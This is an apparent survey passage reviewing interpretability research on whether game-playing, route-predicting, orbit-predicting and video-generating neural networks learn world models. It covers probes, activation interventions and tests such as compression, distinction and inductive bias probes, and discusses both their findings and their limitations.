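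The input to AlphaZero's network contains the whole board, so recovering the positions of the pieces from its activations would show little about what it had learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for facts that must be worked out from the board, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. They also looked for the scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, assigns to a position using human-written rules. They trained linear probes on positions from human games and compared them with probes on the raw input and probes for random labels. Once the network had completed about 64,000 of its million training steps, probes from the tenth layer on recovered Stockfish's overall score with an $R^2$ above 0.75.

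Accuracy for the checkmate threat rose from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probes' mistakes also suggest this. In the 12 positions where the probes most overestimated White's prospects compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, but the network's activations apparently took it into account. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes establish only correlations. They also searched mainly for ideas that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead assumed that a network's knowledge of chess needn't match ours, extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, and asked four leading grandmasters to study them.

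Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further by intervening. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, and switched off the search so that the network had to choose a move in a single calculation. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move to h4.

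Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could check this square by square. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, where the right move was different, and copied the activations for one square into its calculation for the original board. Copying those for the square of the player's move after next (h4, in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it was typically enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying those for the most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

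Jenner and colleagues also traced how information travels between squares through attention heads, components that determine how much each square draws on every other. One head often passed information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero would have cut a 50 per cent probability of the correct move to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. When the researchers blocked information leaving the new square of the piece that would make the later move, only in the heads for that type of piece, the correct move became much less likely in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to calculate what the rook could do from h4 before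 it has moved there, which is part of a dynamics model for chess.

A simple probe identified the later move in 92 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained network. But both the probe and the interventions were tested on a favourable selection of 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, each with a single best line of play. The network may rely on rules of thumb in quieter positions.

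*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. Counting both players' moves, it found clear effects from the fifth move in some types of puzzle and only weak traces of the seventh. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares for one often made the network switch to the other, so it represents more than one continuation. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the pattern of moves, for example on whether the opponent captured on the square where the first piece had landed. Such differences would be unexpected in a general search procedure. The network seems to have learned several partial mechanisms that work in common situations.

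Look-ahead does not always determine the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the last one didn't. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. Most of the correct moves involved sacrificing a piece, and in about two-thirds of the puzzles the network's final choice was a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The search used in training would have put nearly all its weight on the correct moves, so the network's errors did not simply reproduce its training targets.

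Caution was presumably rewarded in most positions in Leela's training games, so the network also plays cautiously in puzzles where caution loses. Anyone who judged it only by its answers to these puzzles would conclude that it couldn't find the winning line.

### Larger and less visible environments

Sokoban and chess suit implicit models unusually well. The whole board is in view, every action has a definite effect, and the rules are the same on every square, so a small set of weights reused across the board can represent the effect of a push. Players who don't look ahead also do badly in both games. Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. The networks' designs also help, since the Sokoban agent and Leela both keep separate activations for each square. Freeman and colleagues had already found in their grid world that such a design can make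 a large difference.

Bush and colleagues report evidence of plans in a differently designed network that played Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. But they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A robot in a real living room can't see behind the sofa, its wheels slip, and a cat may move an obstacle in its path, and weights as simple as the Sokoban agent's couldn't represent all of this.

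The blind agents show that a network can learn a state representation when its surroundings are hidden, and hiding them may even encourage it. However, the agents' houses were static, their movements were exact, and their memories were reset for each attempt. The evidence for maps of things an agent can't see comes from different agents than the evidence for learned rules of change, so it would be premature to assume that one agent will readily learn both.

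The effect of training conditions is the result most likely to carry over to other agents. The blind agent memorised routes when trained in one house and built maps when trained in many, and the Sokoban agent learned to calculate routes from a very large set of levels, too varied for memorising to help much. Agents with a camera seem to have managed without a map that anyone could decode. On this evidence, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns by reward in a single flat will probably memorise the flat, while one that has to clean thousands of different homes with poor sensors would benefit much more from learning a floor plan.

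## What do networks trained on game and route records learn?

Networks trained only on lists of moves can learn to represent the state of the board, and experiments show that they use this representation to predict the next move. The representation can still fail in unusual situations, particularly if the training data contained only sensible games or efficient routes.

These networks are built and trained like language models, but they learn to predict moves or directions instead of words. The Sokoban agent and Leela received the whole board as input, whereas these networks have to infer the board from the moves.

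### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc has to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves records only where the players put their discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, the network's top-rated move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with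 one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with 26 per cent for an untrained network.

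To test whether the network used its representation of the board, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They had to repeat this edit over several layers. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

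### Whether the probe deserves the credit

Melanie Mitchell was not impressed by these results at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she points out that the activations might contain only a compressed copy of the move list, and that a nonlinear probe could itself learn to turn that copy into a board. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this caution about the original probes.

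The untrained network partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe did badly on its activations even though they also contain information about the moves. But training might simply have preserved the moves in a more convenient form. The interventions are harder to explain this way. No legal list of moves corresponds to a board that cannot arise in a legal game, so it is difficult to see how editing a compressed list could have led the network to the right moves for such a board.

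In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered the objection more directly by changing the labels. They used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at best for linear probes using the black and white labels.

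A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $b$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black if $c = 1$ and white if $c = -1$, where

$$c = m \times b$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $m$ and $b$, but not their product. So if the network represents $m$, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the network encodes the board in a simple form.

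Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, similar to the result of the earlier, more complicated method. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove these findings, and that the paper made her rethink her position.

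Only part of this Othello board counts as learned under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which excludes anything that an equally simple function can compute from the input. A square is occupied if its symbol appears in the move list or if it is one of the four central squares, so a linear probe on the input could find the empty squares. Who owns each disc cannot be read this way, because it depends on every capture so far. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped, which is a small part of a dynamics model. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves shifted towards those legal on a board where a disc had not flipped.

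In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language-model designs on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Chess from move text

Random games are unusual training data. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on games by strong human players, it chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and even their nonlinear probes were wrong about more than 9 per cent of squares. But there were only about 140,000 of these games, so a shortage of data could explain the poor result.

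Researchers had already used chess for similar tests. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training transformers on chess moves written in a notation that makes the networks easy to test. Each move names the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches, so a researcher can supply the starting square and check whether the destination the network predicts fits the piece on that square.

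Chess has far more recorded games than Othello. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million human games, given as plain text, one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for an untrained network.

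Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, 41 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the network still moved that piece. With the edit, up to 92 per cent were legal. The edit also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct in the activations, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

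Players in human games, unlike random ones, vary in skill, and the network had learned something about this too. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 69 per cent when applied to an untrained network. When Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, the larger network won only 16.7 per cent against the lowest setting of Stockfish. It won 43.2 per cent when he shifted its activations in the direction of high skill. One explanation he offers is that random moves resemble those of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves.

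### The beliefs of an ideal observer

A list of moves determines the board but gives only clues about a player's skill. The best a network can do with a hidden variable like skill is to represent how likely each possibility is. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do this. They compared activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knows how a hidden process works and infers its current state from its output. Each belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state.

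One example is a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and then repeats. It has three states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after the digit that comes next. An observer who starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. The process can't have been in $S_0$, which always outputs 0. $S_1$ always outputs 1 and $S_R$ does so half the time, so the process is twice as likely to have been in $S_1$ as in $S_R$. It has since moved on one step, so the observer now gives $S_R$ a probability of 2/3 and $S_0$ a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, the process must have been in $S_R$. It is now in $S_0$, so the observer knows the next digit will be 0.

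The general rule for revising a belief $\eta$ after seeing the symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of outputting $x$ while moving from one to the other. Dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. After 01, the observer is certain that a random digit comes next and that a 0 follows it. After 10, the observer considers $S_0$ and $S_1$ equally likely. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A network trained only to predict the next digit can therefore improve its prediction one step later by representing more than its current prediction requires.

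Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a different three-state process, whose ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced the fractal, even for sequences not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map put all the points near the centre of the triangle. However, in this process the beliefs closely track the predictions for the next symbol, which the network had to output anyway.

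Better evidence came from a process that outputs two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two were the same. Different beliefs about the state of this process often give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between beliefs in the network's activations matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-digit predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of every layer to find this structure, because no single layer contained all of it.

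This theory helps explain the Othello results. In a game of random legal moves, the current board determines how likely every continuation is, so the ideal observer's belief is the board. In human games, that belief would also include an estimate of the players' skill, as Karvonen found. But Shai and colleagues studied processes with no more than five states and did not test how the network updates its beliefs. A network of ordinary size also couldn't use a separate direction for every possible Othello board, so it would have to store its beliefs in a compressed form.

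### Many local rules

The Othello transformer has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't track the board by flipping discs move by move, as a programmer probably would. Mitchell describes a study by a group of student researchers who found that it apparently combines many small rules instead. One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, and some of the rules contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

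Later work supports part of this account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to match each neuron to a short set of conditions on the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons examined in one layer. The researchers also switched off the neurons that responded to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. For moves outside the centre of the board, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what their descriptions suggest, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move's probability from falling that far.

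The network doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves as the researchers expected, which suggests that it combines the board with shortcuts.

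Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles rather than to an orrery, and doubts, probably rightly, that it could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. The Sokoban agent could handle bigger levels because its design applied the same weights to every square, but the Othello transformer had to learn about each square separately. Still, a network that uses local rules may have a model of the game. Any network that has to work out a board in eight steps will perform many small calculations in parallel, and a conventional program that checks for legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. Whether the rules cover every case, including rare ones, matters more than whether they are local.

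Some of the structure these networks learn is more abstract than a list of rules suggests. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one network on two copies of Othello that used different symbols for the same squares. The probe directions for the two copies looked unrelated, but after a single rotation of one set in each layer, their similarity was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68. When the researchers rotated the network's activations partway through a game in one set of symbols, it predicted the corresponding moves in the other almost perfectly. They also trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. They could use probes for one game to edit a network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as with that game's own probes. But each network had seen millions of examples of both games, so these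 results don't show that it could adapt to rules it had never encountered.

The Othello network also follows the rules less reliably late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent near the end. They also trained probes that accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones. This is weak evidence of a dynamics model, since the network's output already makes that distinction. The probes could also distinguish the reasons a move was illegal, such as an occupied square or a failure to trap any discs, which is more informative.

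### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network that relies on rules covering only common cases should fail on unusual sequences. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. Each sequence listed an origin, a destination and then directions such as north or southeast. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

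All three networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. But accuracy on single steps can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picked columns at random, without keeping track of the game, would make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

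They therefore tested longer continuations. Let $L(q)$ be the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, where a state is the current intersection together with the destination. Let $L_m(s)$ be the set that network $m$ accepts after the sequence $s$, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. The network has fully recovered the map if

$$L_m(s) = L(q)$$

for every sequence $s$ that leads to $q$. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the network doesn't accept a continuation after one and reject it after the other. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network separates them by the right continuations. In the table, recall is the share of the true differences that the network found, and precision is the share of the differences it drew that were real.

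| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe nearly always identified the taxi's location, yet the networks' predictions from the same location often differed depending on the route taken to reach it. The compression test is strict, because a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. When Vafa and colleagues tested only the next turn, the random-walk network passed every time. Its low score on the full test therefore reflects inconsistencies further along the route.

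The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, using real streets where possible and adding imaginary ones only when a route required them. The random-walk network's map had flyovers and streets running in directions that contradicted their labels. To check whether a few random errors could have caused this, they corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. Both the strange streets and the flyovers were reconstructed from the network's output, however, and the network may not contain any single map.

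The inconsistencies mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, and to 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. Sequences in its training data averaged about 40 items, so at a 1 per cent chance roughly two-thirds of routes would have had no detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network was trained on many roundabout routes, and 74 per cent of its routes were still valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

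The two original Othello networks performed very differently on the same tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and at least 96 per cent of its games stayed legal however often Vafa and colleagues replaced its moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when moves had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced. The score of 0.98 is strong evidence that many local rules can together form a coherent model of a small world.

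The zero for championship games is harder to interpret. That network had far less data, and strong players avoid many legal moves, so its training data did little to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones. The test also assumes that only the board matters. If two human games reach the same board by different moves, the moves may show that one pair of players is weaker, and a good predictor should then predict different continuations. Karvonen's networks had learned to estimate this kind of difference in skill. Differences in skill can't explain, however, why the Othello network broke the rules after a detour.

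### A readable state in an incoherent network

A probe tests whether the state can be read correctly from a network's activations, using the probe's output $g(z)$. A compression test instead examines the network's predictions, $f_2(z)$, which must be the same whenever the state is the same for the network to be coherent. A network can pass the first test and fail the second because the activations usually also contain information about how the sequence reached the state, and the predictions may depend on it. For example, a probe might correctly read a robot vacuum cleaner's position in the hall, even though the robot finds the bedroom door only if it entered the hall from the kitchen.

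Training does little to stop a network from using two separate sets of rules for the same state. The network's error rises if it confuses states that need different predictions, but not if it uses two sets of rules that both work on the sequences in the data. The random-walk network fits this pattern, with nearly perfect distinction and poor compression. Probes can miss the problem because researchers usually test them on ordinary sequences, where both sets of rules work.

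Chess networks can perform very differently on ordinary and unusual games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tested each against an opponent that made only legal moves, but chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The networks trained on the most data had made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary games. Against this opponent, most of the 24 made an illegal move in nearly every game.

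A network trained on 16 million human games seemed to be an exception only when its games began with openings from the training data. The opponent succeeded in under 40 per cent of those games, but in 86 per cent when each side first made 30 random moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark that requires networks to reconstruct exact chess positions, includes positions far from human play for a similar reason. Othello networks have similar limits, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that they don't rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

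Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board their probes read had no causal role in most of their networks. When another opponent tried to make the probe misread the board, the networks trained on the most data made illegal moves. Most of these moves were illegal even on the board the probe reported, so the networks had enough information to avoid them but didn't use it.

Their conclusion seems too strong as a general claim about chess networks, because it relies on reading the board only from the last layer. Karvonen read the board most accurately from earlier layers, and his edits there did change the network's moves. By the last layer, a network may have already used the board, leaving a copy that no longer affects its choice of move. The illegal moves are harder to dismiss, because only 19 per cent of those made by the network trained on 16 million human games would have been legal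 on the board that the probe decoded.

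## Do networks trained on orbits and video learn physical laws?

Some networks trained to predict motion learn to follow the physical law behind it, while others learn a substitute that predicts about as well in conditions like those in training. It can be hard to tell which a network has learned, and researchers still disagree about the best-known case, a network trained on planetary orbits.

A physical law is a very compact dynamics model. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predict a planet's position extremely well, but they describe only orbits. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ from each other:

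$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do the tides and the fall of an apple. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, who led the study of taxi routes, and three colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

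They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, and they supplied the true force for 1 per cent of the observations. The network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of systems, the program returned

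$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. When Vafa and colleagues instead trained a predictor on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity a network might have learned, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, called an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. When a network learns a new task from very few examples, its inductive bias determines what it predicts for other inputs. If it has learned the state of the environment, it should treat two inputs that lead to the same state alike, whatever the new task is.

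The researchers first choose a description of the state, $\phi(x)$, for each input $x$. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set $D$ of labelled inputs. The fine-tuned network's prediction for $x$ is $m_D(x)$. They repeat this with new random labels and calculate two scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{respecting states} &= P\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]\\
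\text{distinguishing states} &= 1 - P\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a counter starts on the first square of a row. "Right" and "right, stay" both take it to square 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" take it to square 3. Four fine-tuned copies of a network might make these predictions:

| Copy | Right | Right, stay | Right, right | Right, right, stay |
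|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four copies provides two pairs of inputs that lead to the same square and four pairs that lead to different squares. The predictions match in six of the eight same-square pairs, so the network scores 0.75 for respecting states. They differ in eight of the 16 different-square pairs, so it scores 0.5 for distinguishing states. A network that always answered 0 would score 1 for respecting states but 0 for distinguishing them, so the test uses both scores. Two squares receive the same random label half the time, so even an ideal network would distinguish them only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

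They trained transformers on random walks along a row of five squares and on Othello games, and compared them with untrained transformers that they fine-tuned in the same way:

| Transformer | Respecting states | Distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|
| Five squares, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five squares, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

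On the row of five squares, the trained transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it often treated two routes to the same square differently. An older type of recurrent network did much better, with scores of 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did better on shorter rows.

Training on Othello did not improve either score. This is surprising, since other researchers could read the board from such networks and change the networks' moves by editing that internal board. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal moves.

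The test is also demanding, because a network may represent every disc correctly and still need many examples to learn an arbitrary label for each complete board, especially when the boards differ in only a few discs. But the scores have practical relevance, since networks that scored better also learned useful functions of the board more easily, such as which player has more discs.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb rather than one law.

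### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The symbols did not indicate that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to recover the bins' positions from the trained network's internal representation of each symbol, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. At that accuracy, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. They argue that a network with such a poor map could not have calculated the force of gravity, which depends on distance.

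This can't be the full explanation, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly. It must have made finer distinctions somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't read, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible. They do show that the bins make learning harder. In a simpler experiment with waves, the error of the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

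where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ is the amount of training data. By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, and the networks then predicted orbits more accurately than those trained on bins.

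What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When the networks could use the last 100, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. When the networks could use only the last two, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks with a long context had learned Kepler's model and those with a short context had learned Newton's.

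Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law determines the next one. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t$$

The terms $2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}$ continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The rest bends its path towards the sun and is proportional to the force.

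A network that is given only two positions can hardly predict the third without calculating this bend. The probe's success therefore shows little more than that the network predicts accurately, though it does confirm that the network calculates the force in a simple form. The task was also easier than the original, because the sun had the same mass in every system. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest, and a network can't work out the sun's mass from two positions.

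The networks that encoded ellipses made better long-term predictions, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Training only for accuracy therefore doesn't favor using forces when a network can use a long history. But if something outside changed the orbit, such as an asteroid striking the planet, a network that used forces would need only two new positions to predict correctly again, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be combining positions from the old and new orbits.

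Liu and colleagues expect that only a model based on forces would work in conditions very unlike the training data, but they did not test this or run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They showed that a transformer can calculate gravity when its designers limit its input, but not that it could apply gravity to a new task.

### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network being examined. They repeated the orbit experiment using a linear probe, which left the trained network's weights unchanged. The probe recovered a force that decreased with the square of the distance, even for solar systems outside the range of the training data. Across their tests, the correlation between predicted and true quantities could exceed 0.9 with a linear probe and fall to about 0.05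 after fine-tuning.

They also traced the failure to fine-tuning, during which the network's later layers lost information about the planet's constantly changing speed and distance and came to rely on masses, which are fixed. The formulas Vafa and colleagues found fit this account, since three of the five contain only a mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernova explosions, but the networks predicted the explosions poorly. Once fine-tuned, such a network still gave apparently accurate estimates of the gas's energy, presumably because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

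These results undermine any claim that the original orbit network contained no information about force. They are less damaging to the claim Vafa and colleagues make, which is about how the network learns new tasks. This matters because engineers often reuse networks by fine-tuning them. If a network discards information about distance as soon as it has to learn about gravity, its inductive bias is not towards Newton's law, regardless of what a probe could read from it beforehand.

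A probe can also find a quantity that the network doesn't use for its predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed from its current ones. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00. But when they replaced the energy encoded in the activations with the value from a different swing, the change in the network's one-step prediction had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01). The network didn't need the energy, since the current angle and speed already determine the next ones.

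Liao and Cao obtained a similar result for a planet's energy. When they trained an extra output on the pendulum network's activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, that output did depend on the energy, with a correlation of 0.97. This is expected, because a pendulum's energy determines how far it swings. The network's original predictions did not depend on energy, which is the more informative finding.

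Their warning applies to the ellipses that Liu and colleagues found, since a network could encode the shape of an orbit without using it to predict the next position. It applies less to the force, because the next position depends directly on the force.

### Copying the closest case

A network trained on video has to find the objects in the pixels before it can apply any law to them. Most video generators also receive a text prompt, which makes them harder to test. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that a generator that shows an apple falling may have learned how things fall, or may just be following a prompt that mentions a falling apple.

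Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training generators from scratch on simulated videos without text. In the simplest videos, a coloured ball moved sideways at constant speed. The generator received three frames, enough to show the speed, and had to produce the rest.

A video generator trained on three million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls whose speed and size were within the range of the training data, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produced on the true videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, and more data and larger networks did not reliably reduce it. The generators failed in the same way on colliding balls and on balls thrown through the air.

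Kang and colleagues left gaps in the training data to find out what the generators had learned instead. A generator trained only on slow and fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. Another, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball turn round. A third, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square as soon as the supplied frames ended. Blue balls and red squares changed shape in all 1,400 tests.

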